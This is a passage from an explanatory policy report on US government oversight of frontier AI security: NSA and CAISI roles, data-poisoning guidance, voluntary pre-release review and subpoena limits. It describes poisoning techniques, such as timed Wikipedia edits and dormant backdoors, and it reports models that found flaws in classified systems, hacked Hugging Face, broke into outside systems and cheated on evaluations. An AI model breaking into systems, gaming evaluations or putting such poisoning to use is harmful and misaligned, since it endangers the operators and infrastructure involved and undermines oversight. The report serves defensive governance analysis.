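The May 2025 guidance is mainly for organizations that use AI in their daily work, including defense contractors, civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It sets out ten practices, most of which are ordinary computer security measures applied to datasets, such as encrypting data, limiting who can see it and wiping drives before reusing them.

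The more specific advice is that operators should use reliable data sources and record each dataset's origin and every later change in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Whoever revises the data should digitally sign the new version. An AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so an assistant that summarizes secret reports produces secret summaries.

The guidance recommends cryptographic hashes to guard against the expired-domain attack. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one pixel of an image produces a different hash. If a dataset's compilers publish a hash for each image, anyone who downloads the dataset can recalculate the hashes and discard images that don't match. This catches images that someone has replaced, but not images that were malicious when the compilers first listed them.

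Other attacks are harder for an operator to stop alone. Wikipedia releases copies of its pages twice a month, at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, so that the false version goes into the dataset even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. NSA cited an analysis that found attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could defend against this by copying pages in a random order or holding back edits for review, but an operator's only defense is to choose copies that a trusted party has checked.

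Data collected automatically from across the web is even harder to protect, because nobody has approved an original version to compare it with. The guidance suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many separate sites, and tells organizations not to use such data if they can't check it properly.

That advice is hard to follow because developers train most large language models partly on text from the open web. An organization that buys a commercial model has little control over its training data. The guidance suggests asking the supplier to certify that the data contained no known compromised material. This has some value, but a supplier could honestly certify it after barely checking the data. The guidance describes filtering data on this scale as an active research problem and a "best-effort endeavor".

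After deployment, operators should watch for data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data. A fraud detector, for example, may get worse because customers' habits change. The guidance offers a rule of thumb that slow deterioration is more likely to be drift and a sudden change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable starting point, but it won't reveal a backdoor that has no effect on performance until an attacker uses it.

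### AI in industrial systems

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work on the guidance for industrial systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which came out on December 3, 2025. AISC was among the agencies that collaborated. The guidance covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment, for example at dams and water treatment plants, where mistakes can injure people.

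Under the guidance, operators should first consider whether they need AI for the task at all. In a fictional example, a system predicts industrial generator failures 30 days in advance. Before starting, the operator sets targets, including a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs, and compares the system with other technologies. In a related example, the AI can read data from the equipment but can't control it.

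The guidance is much stricter about large language models, which can invent plausible but false answers. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. Where an AI system influences the controls, a person should be able to intervene, and the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Staff should keep practicing their manual skills and check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

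Operators should also send data out of the industrial network to the AI system instead of giving it a permanent connection into the network. This makes it harder for an attacker who takes over the AI to reach the pumps and valves. Some equipment now comes with AI built in, so buyers should ask suppliers to disclose it and to let buyers turn it off.

All of this is voluntary, but the audience is wider than the defense contractors and managers of national security systems named in section 6504. A city water utility with no connection to the military, for example, can follow advice that AISC helped write.

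### New duties for AISC in law and policy

Section 6504 originally gave AISC two specific functions. In December 2025, Congress added a third through section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which includes that year's intelligence authorization. AISC must now also develop guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries".

The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI that could allow theft or sabotage. It must also identify the parts of the supply chain and development process that would most help a foreign rival, and ways to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. The NSA Director may work with companies and researchers on a voluntary basis and may provide them with computing resources.

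The law requires the director to publish the guidance but sets no deadline, and it lets him publish at a classified level and decide who receives it. The supply chain guidance of March 2026 covers some of the same topics, but it is meant for a much broader group than the few companies whose model weights a foreign government would most want to steal.

The neighboring sections of the law require intelligence officials to set standards for testing AI models and, with some exceptions, to order the removal of DeepSeek's app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. These sections give AISC no further duties.

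President Trump gave AISC a more active role on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Much of the memorandum is about getting the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but Section 4(c) covers protecting the companies that build it. It directs the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director, "through the AI Security Center", to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days (by October 3).

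The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks" by rivals that train on its answers. The memorandum lists several forms of help that the government may offer:

- intelligence about threats, and technical support like that which defense contractors receive
- joint exercises in which testers attack a company's AI systems to find weaknesses
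- help with vetting personnel
- security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers

A developer facing distillation might learn from threat intelligence that hundreds of apparently unrelated accounts belong to one foreign operation. Help for a data center might include advice on who can enter the building, how staff maintain the servers, and whether someone inside could copy a model's weights onto a drive.

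Section 4(c) extends AISC's work from defense suppliers to the leading AI developers, whether or not they sell to the military, but it does not make AISC the security inspector for private data centers. Partnerships "may include" the listed services, so AISC does not have to provide all of them. Four officials share the task, companies can decline, and the work depends on available funding. The section also doesn't require a public report on which companies have joined or what has improved.

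NSPM-11 assigns two other tasks to the NSA Director and other senior officials, without mentioning AISC. They must write a strategy that includes basic AI security practices for the national security agencies, and propose standard methods for testing AI in national security settings. AISC would be an obvious choice for some of this work. A week later, NSPM-12 expanded the NSA's authority over the cybersecurity of national security systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026). That authority applies to the government's own systems, and NSPM-11 gives the NSA no similar authority over AI developers.

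### The NSA's own use of frontier models

The NSA also uses the kind of models that AISC is supposed to help protect. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organizations could access. At the time, the NSA's parent department was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Their dispute began when the department asked to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes and the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons.

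In June, the public learned that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified government systems. The two accounts of what happened differ substantially.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said at a Senate hearing on June 11 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. On June 23, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, during a test that Anthropic conducted with intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

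A model can find a vulnerability in a system without breaking into it. The official didn't say how many systems were affected, and didn't rule out that the model later exploited some of the flaws. The official's account therefore doesn't disprove Warner's, but it doesn't support the words "broke into" or "almost all". The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) described the test as agencies probing their own defenses and did not claim that an outsider had compromised a real system. How much access the testers gave Mythos at the start would matter a great deal, because classified networks are normally cut off from the internet. Even this more cautious account is worrying, because if Mythos can find these flaws in hours, a foreign government with a similar model and a way into the network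 probably could too. Warner cited the test to argue for mandatory evaluation of frontier models before release.

The NSA's access to Anthropic's models has not been reliable. On June 12, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company responded by disabling both for all customers. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026), though The Next Web reported that the agency had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks.

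By August, the NSA was testing Mythos for attack as well as defense. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, summarizing a New York Times report, said NSA staff were using it to check American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the military's systems would be much harder without Mythos.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on August 27 that the agency was seeking "access to all the models", and that people would check the results to make sure the agency complied with the law. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) lists possible forms of access, including using a service the developer hosts, running a model on government computers, or using it to test the security of classified networks. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026),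 Kosiba did not say which developers were taking part in the government's voluntary testing program, in which the NSA has a key role.

The NSA is also reorganizing. RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), a partisan site's summary of another outlet's reporting, described plans for five new organizations within the agency, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity. They are due to be fully operational by mid-January 2027. AISC could plausibly fit in either of those two, and its placement may affect whether it continues to focus on defense or spends more time helping the agency use AI.

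### Arguments for and against housing the work in an intelligence agency

Perhaps the best reason to put AISC in the NSA is that the agency knows a lot about the people trying to steal American AI. An AI company can see suspicious activity on its own network, but it usually can't read a foreign intelligence service's messages about its plans, as the NSA sometimes can. A civilian agency could pass on the NSA's warnings, but it would get them secondhand and might have to leave out important details.

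The NSA also employs people who break into well-defended foreign networks. They know which protections slow an attacker down, which is useful for defending a data center. Few civilian offices could hire a comparable team, and CAISI couldn't on $10 million a year.

Secrecy can help too, because a developer may not want to tell the government about an unrepaired flaw if the information could leak or become public. The NSA can also test models on classified networks and share the results with people who have clearances. But putting sensitive information in one place creates a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of this risk in connection with Executive Order 14409, under which federal systems could hold details of many companies' models.

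The same secrecy makes AISC's performance hard to assess. The center publishes guidance, but outsiders can't tell how many thefts it has helped prevent or how often companies follow its advice. Section 6504 doesn't require regular public reports. CAISI is not very open about American models either, but its detailed reports on Chinese ones let other researchers examine its methods.

The NSA's domestic role is another concern, because it is a foreign-intelligence agency whose surveillance has caused serious controversy, including over the collection of Americans' communications. Advice on encryption raises few civil liberties problems, but helping to vet a private company's employees raises more, particularly when many of them are foreign nationals. NSPM-11 forbids unauthorized surveillance and limits the partnerships to willing companies. But a company can agree to take part without its employees'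 consent, and the memorandum doesn't specify what information the government could see or keep. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

The NSA's interest in using the models is a harder problem, because it would remain even if the agency published more and followed every privacy rule. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can report it so that the maker fixes it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The NSA has reasons to do both, and models like Mythos will probably give it many more flaws to decide about. A similar conflict could affect how it judges the models. A model that is unusually good at hacking is both a danger to the public and a valuable tool for the agency. The NSA has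 already argued for keeping one that its own department wanted to ban.

The NSA has enough of a stake that the public shouldn't have to rely solely on its private assurances about a model, although none of this shows that the agency has distorted a test or withheld a warning to protect its access. The objection is much weaker for theft prevention, because the NSA, the developers and the public all want to keep model weights away from foreign spies.

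## How frontier models are reviewed before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives the NSA the leading technical role in deciding which models the government will ask to examine before release. The review is voluntary, and the order gives no official the power to approve or reject a model. But the administration has delayed at least one major release simply by asking, and less well-supported reports suggest it has gone further.

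### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of the order puts three officials in charge of the review: the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA Director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA). They had 60 days, until August 1, to set it up, and had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST). The order doesn't mention CAISI, which can formally take part only as part of NIST.

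The officials' first task was to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". Its tasks and scoring are secret, but it may resemble a harder version of ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the classified benchmark measures only cyber skills, a model that gave expert help with nerve agents but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review.

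They then had to set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order neither defines that level nor gives a number for it. The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The Commerce Department is not on this shorter list, so NIST is not guaranteed a say at this step.

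The order doesn't make clear whether the director's "determination" is the choice of threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, took it to mean both in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). That seems right, since somebody has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else.

Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners are organizations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Press accounts often describe the period as the 30 days before public release, but public release may come weeks after the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on that gap. A developer that takes part could therefore wait well over 30 days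 between giving the government access and releasing the model to the public.

The terms of access have to protect the developer's secrets, including from leaks by government insiders. The Congressional Research Service noted that participants may still face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of earlier attempts to break its defenses.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order sets no criteria for choosing them, but another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models.

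Models do not pass or fail at any stage of the review. Section 3 of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Legal analysts at Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days.

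### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready to release before the framework was finished. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the release to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The government had already used a Commerce Department directive that month to restrict two Anthropic models after their release, but Axios described the OpenAI request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

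OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies had access. Axios called these partners "government-approved", but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company told the government who was participating, which suggests a smaller role for officials. OpenAI confirmed that it limited access at the government's request. It objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

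The company's own test results partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

A source told Axios that CAISI tested the model during the preview and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, the same source said the administration had approved a broad launch. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

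A White House official disputed that the administration had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official described the order correctly, but OpenAI restricted its product because the government asked, and described doing so as the best path to a wider release. Another Axios source said Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. If a company feels unable to refuse such a request, the request works much like a licensing rule.

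Think tanks with different politics have made this argument. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto preapproval regime. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) described the later framework as "voluntary" in name only. The GPT-5.6 case partly supports them, but it doesn't show what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused, and the delay was short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees he hoped for a full release a "couple of weeks later", which is about when it came.

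### The framework since August 2026

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been complete by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with industry staff. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Google also took part, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*.

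Only participating companies can see the framework's details, three sources told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The executive order classifies the benchmark but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, so keeping it private was a choice. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

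Public knowledge of the review's scope comes mainly from people familiar with the August meeting. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have models that qualify, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. Ramkumar's sources expected disagreements about what counts as state of the art. If the threshold depends on comparison with the best models, it will rise as they improve. A model that qualified in August 2026 might no longer qualify a year later, even though it would be just as dangerous to a poorly defended hospital.

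Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government probably loses little by exempting Chinese models, because Moonshot was unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, and CAISI can download the company's models after release, as it did with Kimi K3.

The exemption for American open-weight models is harder to defend. Testing before release is more valuable for these models because a company can't take back weights it has published, whereas OpenAI can quickly restrict access to a closed model that proves more dangerous than it thought. The exemption does spare American open developers a delay while they compete with Chinese ones, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that open-source AI has a "tremendous role". Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people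 familiar with the matter, reported that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

The government has not published a list of participants. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part, though this may only mean that they have seen the rules. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for example, are open-weight and therefore exempt. According to Forlini, Google announced in July, before the framework was complete, that officials had received early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

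In late August, the NSA was still negotiating with several developers about carrying out the order. Deputy Director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted "access to all the models", which goes well beyond the framework, since it covers only the most capable closed models. According to ExecutiveGov, he did not confirm that the process was fully running or that any company had given the NSA an unreleased model. Developers that hand over a model for review will want to know whether the agency also plans to use it for its own work.

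The roles of the NSA and CAISI seem to overlap in practice. The NSA handles the classified benchmark and the designation, while CAISI tests unreleased models under its own agreements. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) describes these agreements as covering both national security and public safety. CAISI's tests can include the biological and chemical risks that the benchmark leaves out. No public document explains whether CAISI's results count toward the NSA's decision, or whether a developer must go through two similar sets of cyber tests.

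### A developer that takes part and one that declines

Suppose two American companies have each built a closed model that is very good at hacking. Each plans to release its model to selected organizations on March 1, 2027, and to the public on April 1. One company takes part in the framework and the other declines. The table shows how the order would apply to each if neither changes its plans.

| Date | The developer takes part | The developer declines |
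|---|---|---|
| **Early January** | The company asks whether its model qualifies. The NSA assesses it, and the director designates it a covered frontier model. | The company tells the NSA nothing. The agency has no copy to test. |
| **January 30** | The 30-day window opens, and the government gets access under agreed confidentiality terms. | The company continues its own tests. CAISI may still have access under a separate agreement. |
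| **February** | Government experts test the model and discuss any problems with the company. The two sides choose trusted partners. | The company chooses its early customers alone. |
| **March 1** | The trusted partners get the model and start looking for weaknesses in their own systems. | The early customers get the model. |
| **April 1** | The public gets the model. The company needs no approval. | The public gets the model. The NSA can now test it as an ordinary customer or ask for special access. |

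The 30-day access is for covered models, but the NSA can hardly tell whether a model is covered without testing it or seeing someone else's test results. Developers presumably provide an early version or their own test data, in which case the government is involved well before the 30 days begin.

If the experts found something alarming on February 20, they could ask the first company to strengthen its safeguards or postpone the release. The company could agree, or it could go ahead on March 1 as planned without penalty under the order.

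The second company avoids any delay and keeps its model away from government testers, but it loses the chance to learn about flaws that only people with classified knowledge would find. Its biggest risk is probably having to defend that decision later. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital in May, for example, the company would have to explain why it had turned down a free inspection. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later. The law firm Ropes & Gray similarly warned that companies that sit out may face informal pressure and reputational damage, and that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected standards once most of an industry has joined.

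A company deciding whether to decline would also remember what happened to Anthropic in June. The government has some powers that don't depend on the framework, and a developer can't be sure when officials will use them.

### The encryption episode

A December 2026 report suggests that the administration may influence research as well as releases. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. The companies had not broken this encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

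According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research and complete it. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

Public statements support some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. They said these posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A few days earlier, the NSA had publicly warned organizations to upgrade their encryption. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the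 White House also acknowledged the discoveries after a December 3 meeting with AI companies. It repeated the government's view that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The claims about the pause and the rejected models are much less certain. VandeHei attributed the account to a week of conversations in Washington and San Francisco and didn't identify any source, even by job. The article doesn't name any rejected model, give dates or cite a document. "Several models" could refer to publicly known cases, since the government had restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, or to models the public hasn't heard of, which would be far more significant.

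The word "rejected" is also hard to reconcile with the order, which rules out a preclearance requirement, and with the White House's insistence in July that it doesn't grant permission. Officials may have advised against a release and the company may have agreed, which would be consistent with the GPT-5.6 case. People on either side might describe that as a rejection.

It seems plausible that companies were asked to pause the research, because the joint statement confirms that the work existed and the NSA had an obvious reason to worry. Such a request would go beyond section 3, which provides for testing models and choosing who gets them early, but not for asking a company to stop working on a branch of mathematics. VandeHei thought the cooperation looked like "smart, proactive thinking", and a temporary pause may well have been sensible while organizations upgraded their encryption. But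 the public cannot find out who asked for the pause, how long it was meant to last or whether the companies complied.

### Objections to the framework, and replies

The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. Cheating of the kind CAISI has found could lead the NSA to designate a model for a skill the model lacks. The agency might also miss a dangerous model because the benchmark tested the wrong things.

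The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers, which work mainly for the government, as outside assessors of the models. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Agencies whose staff have security clearances would still make the final decision. The centers don't depend on AI companies for money. The federation answers the complaint that another layer of review would be slow and expensive by noting that the centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

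In the NSA's defense, the director has to consult three other officials, and sharing a secret benchmark with more people makes a leak more likely. Designation also has no direct legal consequences, though companies may not feel entirely free to ignore it. The federation's proposal would probably catch technical errors but do less about a conflict of interest, because the centers would work for the department that includes the NSA.

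A related complaint is that developers can't tell in advance whether a model will qualify. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argued that the government should publish the types of capability that trigger designation, the standard of evidence and the process the director follows. Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train a model to score just below the threshold, but the government could publish the general categories without revealing test questions. The order also lets a developer ask about its model during development and lets officials share their assessments. This helps companies already talking to the NSA, but not those still deciding whether to take part.

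Early access for trusted partners raises a question of fairness. A bank that gets a powerful model a month early can fix its systems before criminals get the same tool, while its competitors can't. Ropes & Gray warned of a tiered system in which some companies get better access than others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point about the rules as a whole, which the biggest companies have seen and most open-source developers have not. A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the rules to be published. It is also unclear whether allied governments can be partners. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about the framework.

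A list of partners could show attackers where to find an unreleased model, which is a good reason to keep the names secret, but not the criteria for choosing them. The federation suggested that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organization does. An attacker would learn very little from a rule that favored, for example, power grid operators with a secure place to run the model.

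The last objection is that companies may decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. In an August letter to Trump, five Democratic senators criticized the system for lacking a legal basis and asked him to work with Congress on a law to make testing permanent. They also complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models while Chinese ones seem cheaper and more predictable to use.

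Cairncross said at a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours of going through the process, and that a flexible structure would encourage companies to share information. He has a point about detailed technical rules, since a test that was difficult in January may be trivial by June. But the argument is much weaker against a simple duty to give the government access to models before release. Congress could write that duty into law once and let experts choose the tests and change them as needed.

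One advantage of voluntary review is that it could start quickly, and it may get more candid cooperation from companies that want good relations with the government. For now, the few developers most likely to have covered models seem willing to take part, so the gap is mainly a future problem. It would become serious if one of them fell out with the administration, or if a new company with less reputation to protect caught up.

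### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits the companies to policing themselves and covers some of what the executive order leaves out. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* described the commitment as voluntary and "morally binding", meaning it has no legal force.

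According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quoted much of the text, each company promised four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
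2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The promise to monitor models during training is important because a review before release can come too late. OpenAI had not yet released the model that hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had also broken into outside systems. A 30-day review window at the end of development would not have prevented an attack that happened months earlier, but an auditor who checked how well a company isolates its test systems might have.

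The NSA tries to measure how good a model is at hacking, while an auditor under the accord would check whether the company's safeguards and monitoring work as the company intends. A model that scores poorly on the NSA's benchmark could still be a risk if its developer monitors it carelessly.

The value of an audit will depend on who does it and how much they can see. Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor may be reluctant to upset a client. The commitments do not require the companies to publish the results or send them to CAISI or the NSA. A bad report would go to the board committee, which could demand changes but would also have to consider the company's schedule and share price. The companies also plan to set the standards among themselves. They know the technology best, but they have an interest in standards they can easily meet.

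The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) noted that Trump called the approach "self-policing". However, the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A separate interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its October 4 announcement, or by about February 1, 2027.

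At the December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The White House published the dates but did not announce any penalty for missing them.

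## What the two centers cannot compel, and which federal bodies can

Neither CAISI nor AISC can make an AI developer hand over a document, answer a question or postpone a release. Other federal agencies can do some of these things, but Congress gave them their powers for other purposes, such as protecting consumers or keeping military technology away from rivals. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its power over exports, which led Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline for 18 days.

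### How an administrative subpoena works

Only Congress can give an agency the power to issue administrative subpoenas, although a few statutes give a subpoena power to the president, who can then delegate it. In a report to Congress in the early 2000s, the U.S. Department of Justice counted about 335 subpoena powers across the executive branch. Most federal agencies had at least one.

The agency issues the subpoena without first asking a judge or a grand jury. The recipient can comply, negotiate a narrower demand, or ask a court to change or cancel the subpoena. If the recipient refuses, the agency has to ask a federal district court to enforce it, either directly or through the Attorney General, depending on the statute. The court asks the recipient to justify the refusal and, if the reasons aren't good enough, orders it to comply. A recipient that defies the order can face penalties for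 contempt.

An agency can demand information without the probable cause that police need for a search warrant. The main test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt companies to report how they were obeying an earlier decree. The companies called this a fishing expedition, but the Supreme Court ruled against them even assuming they were right. It compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion, or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

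Under *Morton Salt*, a court checks that the inquiry is within the agency's authority, that the demand is "not too indefinite" and that the information is "reasonably relevant". To show good faith under *United States v. Powell*, a 1964 tax case, an agency must have a legitimate purpose, seek information relevant to that purpose, not already have the information, and have followed the required procedures. The Justice Department's report described the burden on a challenger as steep. The challenger has to prove "institutionalized bad faith", not just that one official had bad motives.

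An AI investigator with a clear mandate would probably pass these tests easily. If Congress had given CAISI subpoena power and the job of investigating cases in which a model breaks into outside systems, CAISI could have used that power after OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It could have demanded the records of the model's actions and the emails in which staff discussed the security of the test environment, since both are plainly relevant. A demand for every email the company had ever sent would probably be too broad. OpenAI could still have fought the subpoena in court and appealed if it lost, which might have taken months. In reality, CAISI would have failed at the first step because no statute gives it subpoena power.

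The courts' deference to agencies may not last. *Gov't Subpoena Powers Face Reckoning In Healthcare Battles* (Albarazi, 2025) described an "unprecedented challenge" to it in the federal courts. Just Security's *No Warrant, No Problem* criticized the Department of Homeland Security for using administrative subpoenas to get information about critics of its immigration enforcement. An AI agency with a loosely worded subpoena power could misuse it similarly, for example to find out which of a developer's employees had talked to journalists.

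### Seven powers compared

The table lists the powers an agency would most likely want when examining an AI developer. CAISI has no authorizing statute, so its column mostly describes what developers let it do. The relevant laws for AISC are section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025 and section 6601 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026.

| Power | CAISI | AISC |
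|---|---|---|
| **Demand documents** | No statute. Developers choose what to share under their agreements. | No. Section 6504 covers guidance and promotion, and section 6601 lets the NSA Director work with companies on a voluntary basis. |
| **Take testimony** | No statute. Staff can talk to willing employees, but can't summon them or put them under oath. | No. Neither section mentions witnesses. |
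| **Inspect premises** | No statute. A visit needs the developer's consent. | No. A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, provides for help with data center security, but only at willing companies. |
| **Obtain a model** | No statute. CAISI relies on its agreements for closed models and downloads open-weight ones. | No. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA Director a role in reviewing models, but developers decide whether to provide them. |
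| **Require incident reports** | No statute. Its October 2026 guidance on incidents is voluntary. | No. Companies can report attacks to the NSA if they wish. |
| **Impose penalties** | No statute. | No. Neither section creates an offense or a fine. |
| **Stop a release** | No statute. CAISI can warn the developer and other agencies. | No. Neither section covers releases, and the executive order does not authorize a licensing requirement. |

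NIST has subpoena power for investigating building failures, but that power comes from a separate statute and doesn't extend to AI. The federal law on reporting cyber incidents gives the job of collecting reports to CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, not to either center.

The NSA Director can give AISC new functions, such as studying AI incidents, but cannot give it subpoena power, which requires a statute.

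Ordinary subpoena law also suits models less well than documents. A model's weights are a computer file, so a broad enough subpoena might cover a copy, but evaluators would also need suitable hardware, the software that runs the model and probably help from the people who built it. They might also want a version with its safeguards removed, and a subpoena for existing records doesn't obviously require a company to create one. A law that gave CAISI a right to models would need to address these matters.

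### The NSA's powers over networks and communications

AISC's parent agency has considerable powers, which makes it easy to overestimate what the center can do to a developer.

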